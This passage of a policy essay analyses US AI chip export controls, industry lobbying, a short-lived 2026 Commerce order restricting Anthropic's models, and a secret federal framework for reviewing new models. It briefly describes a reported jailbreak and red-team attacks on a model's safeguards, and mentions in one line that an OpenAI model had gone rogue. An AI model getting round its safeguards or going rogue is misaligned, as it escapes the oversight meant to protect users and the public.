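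The two companies also disagreed about the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to stay within the 2023 limits. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the government to "close this loophole", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The government banned H20 sales to China in April, and Nvidia warned that this would cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter. In July the government reversed the ban. By early August it had begun to issue licences, and Huang met President Trump that same week, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia scores US export licence win, clears path for AI chip sales* (2025). John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, thought that "some CEOs talked the president into it", according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025).

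Nvidia won again that winter, this time over the GAIN AI Act, which would have required it to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Eastland reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, led the effort to strip the act from the yearly defence bill, and that the senator behind the act later accused the company of spending $5 million to defeat him. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying at $640,000 in 2024 and $6 million in 2025.

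In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese buyers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. A rule of January 2026 ended the presumption that export licences would be refused. Officials would instead review each application, and the chips had to be independently tested in the United States. China could buy no more than half as many as American customers did, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

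### Divisions among the AI developers

Not all AI developers sided with Anthropic. In September 2026 OpenAI, Google and Nvidia belonged to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that was asking Congress to drop three bills on chip exports. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reported that Anthropic supported all three bills and quit the association. The council described its members as aligned against the bills, but this does not prove that OpenAI had pressed for that position.

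OpenAI moved towards Anthropic's view over the following two months. In January 2025 it had asked the government to limit exports of the most capable AI models to allied countries, much as the government already did with chips. By October 2026 it was lobbying less vocally for strict limits on chip sales. In November it privately told lawmakers that it supported tighter controls, according to Kasanmascheff in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*. OpenAI has argued publicly that an American lead in chips would let American developers pace their work responsibly and give governments more time to strengthen oversight.

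These positions mostly follow from what each company sells. Nvidia sells chips, so it loses money directly when a market is closed to it. Anthropic sells access to its models, and Chinese rivals with fewer chips are weaker competitors. It also depends on a limited supply of computing power, and more may be available to it if fewer chips go to China. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He thought the lead could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese firms had not used distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

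### Why the approved chips did not arrive

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published normally confidential licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD had sought permission to send 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868. None had shipped by May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Commerce official told the committee in July that deliveries had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped them.

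About 272,000 of the approved chips were for four companies on the Pentagon's list of firms it says aid China's military. Eastland and Ford note in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent was formally on the list when officials approved the licences.

Beijing caused much of the delay. In December 2025 the Chinese government had not approved any H200 purchases and was considering requiring companies that bought H200s to buy Chinese chips as well (Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025)). In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Beijing had still not let Chinese companies buy H200s.

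The United States had formally loosened its control, but the chips still did not reach China because China wanted to build up its own chip industry. Huawei clearly gains from the American regulation, which it did not ask for. Critics of the controls have long warned that shutting Nvidia out of China would give Huawei a protected home market.

### The tightening of late 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they could not buy. Chinese developers had been using chips in Malaysia or Singapore over the internet. The rule requires anyone who supplies a data centre to get a licence if the centre will give a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips provide. It also requires licences for advanced chips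 going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Commerce Department to issue it, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that the government was divided. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such services, so a court might find that it lacked the power to issue the rule without Congress. The rule took effect on 19 November. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, and Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC halted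 some shipments to Chinese customers (Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*).

Nvidia had meanwhile lost much of its influence in Congress. Officials had investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, over suspected chip smuggling.

The three bills that the trade association had opposed then moved ahead. The changes to one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, show how much the politics had changed. The version a House committee approved in January would have banned Blackwell sales to China for at least two years (Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026)). By September, Curi found, negotiators had cut a two-year waiting period to 18 months. The November version would ban sales of the most advanced chips permanently. In early December the last committee chairman whose consent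 the bills needed agreed to include all three in the defence bill, with few changes.

If Congress passes the bills, a president would need its consent to loosen the controls on AI chips. That would remove the route Nvidia used to win its exemptions in 2025. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the equivalent limits on chipmaking machines, in another of the three bills, almost immutable.

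### Protection for American AI firms, or a shared fear of China?

Critics suspect American developers of supporting the controls to hold back competitors. Chinese open-weight models are cheaper and not far behind. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, believes the American companies are sincere about safety but also have "some commercial anxiety" (Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Anthropic's lobbying is public, and Congress was moving towards what the company had asked for.

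Anthropic's lobbying explains less about the controls than it seems to. The US government imposed the first ones almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Anthropic had no product on the market. In 2025 Anthropic asked the government to keep the Diffusion Rule and the H20 ban, but the government dropped both.

Support from both parties explains more of why the controls have lasted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the January bill 42 to 2 despite White House opposition (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Republican chairmen who had attended a classified briefing with the CIA and the NSA said the controls had strengthened America's advantage. Elizabeth Warren, one of the most liberal senators, and Jim Banks, a conservative Republican, both wanted tougher limits. But the parties did not agree on controls in general. Ted Cruz, the Republican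 who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the Diffusion Rule would "crush American semiconductor leadership". The shared fear of China also did not stop Trump from releasing the H20 and the H200, because existing law did not require Congress's approval.

The security and protection explanations are hard to separate while every new control both restrains China and helps American developers. Measures that do only one of these would provide the most useful evidence. The GAIN AI Act would have done more for American buyers than for security, and it failed. Its failure counts a little against the protection explanation, but it may show only that Nvidia had more influence than the AI developers. A better test is whether members of Congress who favour chip controls also favour security measures that cost American AI companies money, such as limits on selling their own models abroad.

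The exemption for American companies in the November rule can also be tested. If diversion is less common at American-owned data centres, enforcement records should show it, and if they don't, the exemption looks more like a favour. Drafts and emails showing who proposed the exemption would also help explain it.

The case against Anthropic is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Its effort to influence policy is well documented, and policy was moving in the direction it wanted in late 2026, but the scandal at Nvidia and support for the controls in both parties could have produced the same result without that effort.

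### Whose losses count

The measures differ in who paid for them, and this seems to have affected how long they lasted.

| Measure | Who bore much of the cost | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Nvidia, American cloud companies, buyers in most countries | Never enforced, formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | Nvidia | Reversed after three months |
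| Near-total ban on H200 sales | Nvidia, Chinese buyers | Replaced by case-by-case licences |
| Ban on Blackwell sales | Nvidia, Chinese buyers | In force, and Congress may make it permanent |
| Rule on rented computing power, November 2026 | Chinese developers, data centres in Southeast Asia, foreign chipmakers | In force |

This pattern suggests that controls are more likely to last when they hurt foreign or small firms than when they hurt a large domestic one. Foreign firms have no voters to press Congress, and small firms have few lobbyists. Nvidia had money and a chief executive with access to the president, and it twice won back part of what it had lost.

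The Blackwell ban is an exception, since it hurt Nvidia but stayed in force throughout. Security officials regarded Blackwell chips as the greater danger, so the perceived threat matters as well as the size of the firm. Large American companies were also on the other side by late 2026. Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying between July and September, compared with $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, though their accounting methods differ. The pattern could be a coincidence, because there are so few measures and the condition was drawn from the same cases it explains.

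The November rule will test the condition again. The Commerce Department is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. If the condition holds, any relief that follows should reach Nvidia and the American cloud companies before it reaches data centres in Malaysia.

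## Two federal controls on AI developers that were withdrawn

Since 2023 the federal government has imposed and then withdrawn two controls on American AI developers, separate from the chip controls that limit what developers in other countries can buy. The first, a duty to report large training runs, lasted less than 15 months. The second, a licence requirement for two Anthropic models, lasted 18 days. Both count against the claim that emergency controls persist, although the government can still use the legal powers behind them.

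### A Korean War law with an expiry date

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. The act has had an expiry date from the start, and in 1953 Congress let four of its seven parts lapse. The government lost its powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and property loans. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, counts at least 53 renewals of the act and at least two lapses in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

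Under the surviving parts of the Defense Production Act, a president can make companies put defence orders first and can lend to or subsidise producers. Presidents have stretched the meaning of national defence far. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists uses for vaccines, medical supplies, munitions, clean energy, minerals and natural gas. President Trump added oil in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. In a Cato Institute essay, *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) objects that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidise industries they favour.

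Congress has given the programme at least $13.1 billion since the 2020 fiscal year, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027. Companies that receive this money have a reason to want the act renewed. Congress also has reasons to renew it, since members of both parties have wanted to use it in various crises.

Recent renewals have been short. The act's expiry date moved from September 2025 to January 2026, and then to September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill that Trump signed on 2 September, moved it to 11 December. A House bill would extend the act to 2031 and let the president give government orders priority only after the declaration of a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The committee responsible approved it 41–0 in April, but by August no senator had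 introduced a matching bill.

The act fits Higgs's pattern fairly well. Congress let its harshest powers lapse in the last months of the Korean War but kept the rest, which later presidents put to new uses.

### The duty to report large training runs

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on artificial intelligence. Its section on American developers relied on a part of the Defense Production Act that lets a president collect information from companies about the country's industrial strength. Biden did not declare an emergency over AI or describe the reporting duty as temporary, so the duty resembles an emergency control mainly because of the law he used.

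A company that was training a very large model, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department. It also had to report how it protected the model's parameters from theft and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do something dangerous. These requirements applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations in total, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ calculations a second for AI training.

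An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second in AI training, so 20,000 of them running at full speed would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ in about 58 days. Real training runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, at about a fifth of the threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

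In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned the duty into a quarterly report. Officials thought no more than 15 companies would have to file one. Critics argued that Congress had written the act to help factories produce for war, not to supervise software developers, but the courts never had to decide whether they were right. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The department never finished its rule.

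Two things outlasted the duty. One is the power to collect information. In November 2026 the Commerce Department and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what holds back 3D printing for defence, which Newsroom America lists under the act. A later president could use the same power to ask AI developers about training runs, provided that the act has not expired. (A few of its provisions are permanent, but this is not one of them.)

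The other is the AI Safety Institute, an office the Commerce Department set up in November 2023, which did much of the work the order called for. The Trump administration kept it and in 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official said the department assesses AI models there. The agency's survival after the order was withdrawn fits Higgs's account. But Britain created a similar institute at almost the same time without any such order, so the United States might have created one anyway.

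### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Mythos 5 is much more useful for hacking, and Anthropic had not released it widely.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

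According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that outside testers, including the American and British governments, had helped to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours, and that none had found a universal way to defeat them.

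Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but independent testers could check its claim about other models. The company also conceded that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a general jailbreak eventually. It therefore argued that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would stop new releases across the industry.

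The government's case is harder to assess because officials published little of it. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

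### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department often sends such letters privately to chip companies to tell them they need a licence for a particular customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the letter had a weak legal basis. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but its restriction applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a provision that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Even if that provision covered the models, the department still had to show that letting someone use them was an export.

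Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the rules call a "release," can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and had said that potential access to technology was not a release.

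The best argument for the department is that foreign companies could use their access for distillation. But according to the essay, engineers can also slowly reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules do not treat sharing that program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Some of the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology, but the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

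The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the letter. The withdrawal made a ruling less likely, which leaves the department free to use the same theory again. The department's November rule on rented computing power raises a similar question about whether access over the internet is an export.

### How the order ended

Anthropic sent staff to Washington. Tom Brown, a co-founder, reportedly took over the negotiations from Dario Amodei, the chief executive. On 26 June the government let the company provide Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and agencies. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that a licence was no longer needed, and Fable 5 began to return the next day.

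*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models. Neither side described the technical changes that had satisfied the department (NDTV Profit, 2026), but Anthropic did announce that Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026).

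Mythos 5 came back only for vetted American organisations. This restriction may not be just a remnant of the order, because Anthropic had already judged the model's hacking abilities too powerful for wide release (News Anyway, 2026). In April it had offered the previous version only to selected companies, so that they could strengthen their defences first. The government's role in choosing the users was new.

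In late June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of trusted partners but warned that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default". Ramzanali and Lenhart say informal talks ended this restriction within weeks too. Because the restriction was a request, it had no expiry date, and customers had no order to challenge in court. The practice may outlast the restriction, because an executive order Trump signed earlier in June provides for officials and developers to choose early users together.

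| Control | Legal basis | In force | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs | Executive order under the Defense Production Act | October 2023 to January 2025 | The act and the testing centre |
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Letter under the 2018 export law | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Anthropic's promises, and a legal theory that no court had rejected |
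| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None | A few weeks from June 2026 | A precedent for choosing early users |

### Why neither control lasted

The two controls ended for different reasons. The reporting duty placed little burden on the few companies it covered, and it ended because the presidency changed hands. A president can issue or revoke an executive order without a vote. Similarly, Boin and his colleagues found that New Deal agencies lasted much longer on average if Congress had created them by law.

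Political incentives explain these outcomes better than the legal default does. Biden's AI order would have stayed in force if Trump had done nothing, but he revoked it within hours of taking office, which kept a campaign promise. The Iran emergency would lapse if a president did nothing, yet presidents keep renewing it, and ending it would invite accusations of weakness.

The June order ended under the president who had imposed it. It burdened a large American company whose founders could negotiate directly with the commerce secretary. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so the shutdown also affected many customers. The Commerce Department could also cancel a letter by sending another, without a vote or a public hearing. Nvidia likewise won back some chip sales that the executive branch could permit on its own. It did not win back sales of Blackwell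 chips, so a large company's opposition is not always enough.

The order may also have ended because it had worked. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, which implies that the risks had fallen. If Anthropic fixed a serious weakness, 18 days was long enough. If the weakness was trivial, the order was a mistake. If it was serious and remained, the government withdrew the order too soon. Publishing the department's evaluation, even with the technical details removed, would help show which is true.

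Officials did not act as though they wanted to keep the licence requirement. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and his bureau had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. But the bureau was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and Kessler reminded developers that it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the review process in the June executive order. The department had given up the restriction but kept the threat of another, which took almost no effort to maintain.

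### Did rivals gain from the June order?

Some rivals probably gained a little. Critics said the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. OpenAI might have expected to win customers who could no longer use Fable 5, but by the end of the month the government was limiting OpenAI's new model too. Organisations that officials approved as early users of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 gained an advantage over competitors who had to wait, although this benefited customers rather than AI developers.

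None of this shows that a rival brought about the order. The nearest thing to evidence concerns Amazon, which CNN identified as the partner that had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon builds its own AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so the shutdown cost it business. It may simply have been worried about the flaw.

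Others suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had formally labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. A federal judge later suspended the label. Just Security described the suspicion as speculation, which it said the Commerce Department could end by explaining the threat. If the suspicion were correct, the order would be an abuse of power, but it would be capture only if a competitor had arranged it.

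### The worry that controls on AI end too easily

Many critics of the June order did not want the government to do less. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with the power to require safety testing. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who describe rule by executive deal as less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

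The reporting duty is a strong example for these critics. When it was withdrawn in January 2025, nobody claimed that large models had become safer. Outside estimates suggest that xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, was among the first models to pass the 10²⁶ threshold. Officials therefore lost a regular source of information because of an election, just as the duty was starting to matter and the risk that had prompted it was growing.

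The duty required companies to report but did not let the government stop anything. Had it still been in force when OpenAI announced in July 2026 that one of its models had gone rogue, the reports might have told officials more about how the company protected and tested its models, but they would not necessarily have revealed the problem in advance.

The June order is weaker evidence for the critics because it is unclear whether any danger remained when it ended. They can still object to how it ended, because the public does not know what Anthropic changed and Anthropic's promises bind no other company. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* similarly says the executive order could leave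 gaps if major developers decline to take part.

One reply to this worry is that Kessler's threat may persuade companies to cooperate even without a standing rule. Another is that states have begun to do by statute some of what the federal government stopped doing by order. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to state officials, and a new governor cannot revoke those laws alone.

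A federal statute would make a control harder to drop for bad reasons but also for good ones, as the airlines' forty years of protection show. Some controls do much less harm than others if they turn out to be mistakes. If the reporting duty had proved pointless, perhaps 15 companies would have filled in a form four times a year. A needless shutdown deprives millions of people of a product and may help foreign competitors. The case for a statute, which one president could not undo alone, is therefore stronger for reporting than for orders to withdraw a model.

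## The unpublished federal framework for reviewing new models

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked AI developers to voluntarily let the government examine new models. Both steps followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The order did not declare an emergency or describe the reviews as temporary, so it only partly fits the definition of an emergency control. Unlike the restriction on Anthropic, it was still in place in December.

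### What the order asks of developers

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

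The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after the partners receive the model. Mondaq reports that the government had earlier considered a 90-day review.

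Trump included an assurance that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as authority for a licensing system, but they can still use other laws, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic ten days later. Under another clause, the order gives no one, including developers, any right they could enforce in court.

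Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing either, and left out some leading developers. The order added a role for the NSA, a threshold based on cyber ability, and a government say in who gets a model first.

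### What is known about the framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had met its deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day, officials went through it with staff from invited companies. The White House planned to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

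The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By early December there was no sign that the White House had published them.

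The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another seven-page document is a draft of the executive order from 24 May, which officials offered as the record of their legal authority. The other 28 records are emails and one letter to AI labs, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a model. Officials claimed that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that they could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

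The government was already clearing early users five weeks before it finished the framework. Officials said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's cyber office. This suggests that companies propose partners and officials approve them, which is milder than what Altman had called "the government picking the customers". The list does not show how many names officials rejected.

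Some of this secrecy makes sense. If the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry American officials. Knowing how long a review takes or how a company applies for one seems less likely to help an attacker.

### The developers who were left out

On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential. But they warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*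 (2026) reports that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

The exclusion was partial. Axios reported that Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, had staff at the August meetings and that open models came up there, but Nvidia is not a typical small developer.

Missing a meeting does not shut a company out of the market. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). Protect Democracy describes it as covering models whose developers keep the code private. If that is right, open-weight developers escape the review and the burden falls on incumbents. If the framework does cover open-weight models, their developers have more reason to complain, because cautious officials might take longer to review models whose parameters nobody can recall once they are public.

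Secrecy hurts even companies whose models are well below the threshold. A start-up that doesn't know the threshold can't tell investors whether its next model will need a review. It can ask, but a company that helped design the framework may know the answer before it starts training.

The charge of capture needs evidence that the large companies sought this advantage. They had the opportunity. The order required officials to design the framework with developers, and in early July the government was negotiating release standards with AI companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. But there is no public record of what the companies asked for, or that any of them asked officials to keep the framework secret or leave others out.

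### When a review widens the leader's advantage

Suppose that a follower finishes each model 120 days after the leader finishes an equally capable one. That is roughly the four-month lag that Erickson gave for Meta's open models. Suppose also that the leader finishes a new model every 180 days, that reviews begin when a model is finished, and that each company releases its model to everyone as soon as the review ends. If the leader's review takes *r*ₗ days and the follower's takes *r*_f, then

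gap between releases = 120 + *r*_f − *r*ₗ

Counting from the day the leader finishes its first model gives these results.

| Reviews | Leader releases | Follower releases its equivalent | Gap | Days in each cycle when the two are level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 0 | Day 120 | 120 days | 60 |
| 30 days for both | Day 30 | Day 150 | 120 days | 60 |
| 30 days for the leader only | Day 30 | Day 120 | 90 days | 90 |
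| 30 days for the leader, 90 for the follower | Day 30 | Day 210 | 180 days | 0 |

Reviews of equal length leave the gap unchanged. Reviewing only the leader narrows it by 30 days. The gap widens only if the follower waits longer than the leader. If the follower waits 90 days, its model comes out on day 210, the same day as the leader's next one, so customers could never buy a model from the follower that matched the leader's best.

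Equal delays may still hurt the follower more. A start-up with enough money for a year spends a twelfth of it during a 30-day review, while a large company can keep selling other products. The third case also depends on the follower working independently. If it relies on distillation from the leader's released model, a 30-day delay for the leader also delays the follower by 30 days, and the gap stays at 120 days. The order also doesn't restrict what developers do with their own models during a review, so the leader can use a finished model to help build the next one.

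The NSA's threshold partly determines which case is closest to reality. If the director raises it as the best models improve, followers will tend to stay below it, and the review will mostly slow the leaders. If the threshold stays fixed, followers will cross it a few months after the leaders. Officials might then review their models quickly, having already examined models of similar ability, or more slowly if they don't know the company and haven't agreed confidentiality terms with it. The government could settle much of this by publishing each review's start and end dates, which would reveal nothing about the tests.

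### Is a voluntary review a licence?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that signed the September letter, calls the arrangement licensing in practice. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the administration decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when they reach the public. His main evidence is the order of events. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June, OpenAI accepted a limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and the administration then approved a wide launch. Conner thinks OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat a request from the same government as optional.

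Some people with different politics agree with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a 26 June post published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, described the order as creating a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". An AI executive who spoke anonymously to Politico used much the same words, The Next Web (2026) reported.

The administration says the framework is voluntary. The document's title includes the word, and the order disclaims mandatory licensing and sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part. Officials have said little more in public.

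The restriction on Anthropic is weaker evidence for Conner than he suggests. Anthropic had already let government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards when the department restricted the model, so the restriction was not a punishment for refusing a review. Kessler's remark in July that the department had tools to use on developers who did not cooperate supports Conner better, because it ties the threat to the review. The clearest test would be a developer releasing a covered model without a review. No developer is known to have tried, perhaps because they are afraid to or because they don't much mind the reviews.

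Conner thinks presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, and he wants Congress to write that power into law, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He warns that under the present arrangement, the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and turn down the Democratic National Committee. His example is hypothetical, but if it happened while the lists of partners were secret, outsiders would have no obvious way to find out.

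### What the reviewers stand to gain

The NSA gains the most from the order. Its director sets the threshold, and the government gets access before the trusted partners do. The NSA hacks foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so a model that is good at hacking is as much a potential tool for it as a threat. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the review window to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA therefore has reason to defend early access, though there is no public evidence that it lobbied for the order. After 2001, the NSA had to persuade Congress each time its surveillance powers came up for renewal, but its early access to AI models does not require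 a renewal vote.

The civilian testing office has done worse. In autumn 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has filled in since. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

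Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter findings or play them down to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. If the critics are right, the change would serve the industry, but it would count as capture only if companies had pushed for it.

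OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It might want a sympathetic regulator or competent testing. The delay example suggests it might also want shorter reviews, which more testers could make possible. Followers would benefit from shorter reviews too, and they are more likely to be stuck in a queue behind better-known companies. A well-funded centre could therefore make entry easier, whatever OpenAI's motive.

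So far there is little evidence that licensing bodies use a crisis to expand. CAISI would be the natural agency to run a licensing system, yet it lost two directors while worry about AI was growing fastest, and the order gave its parent institute only a consulting role.

### The White House accord of 29 September

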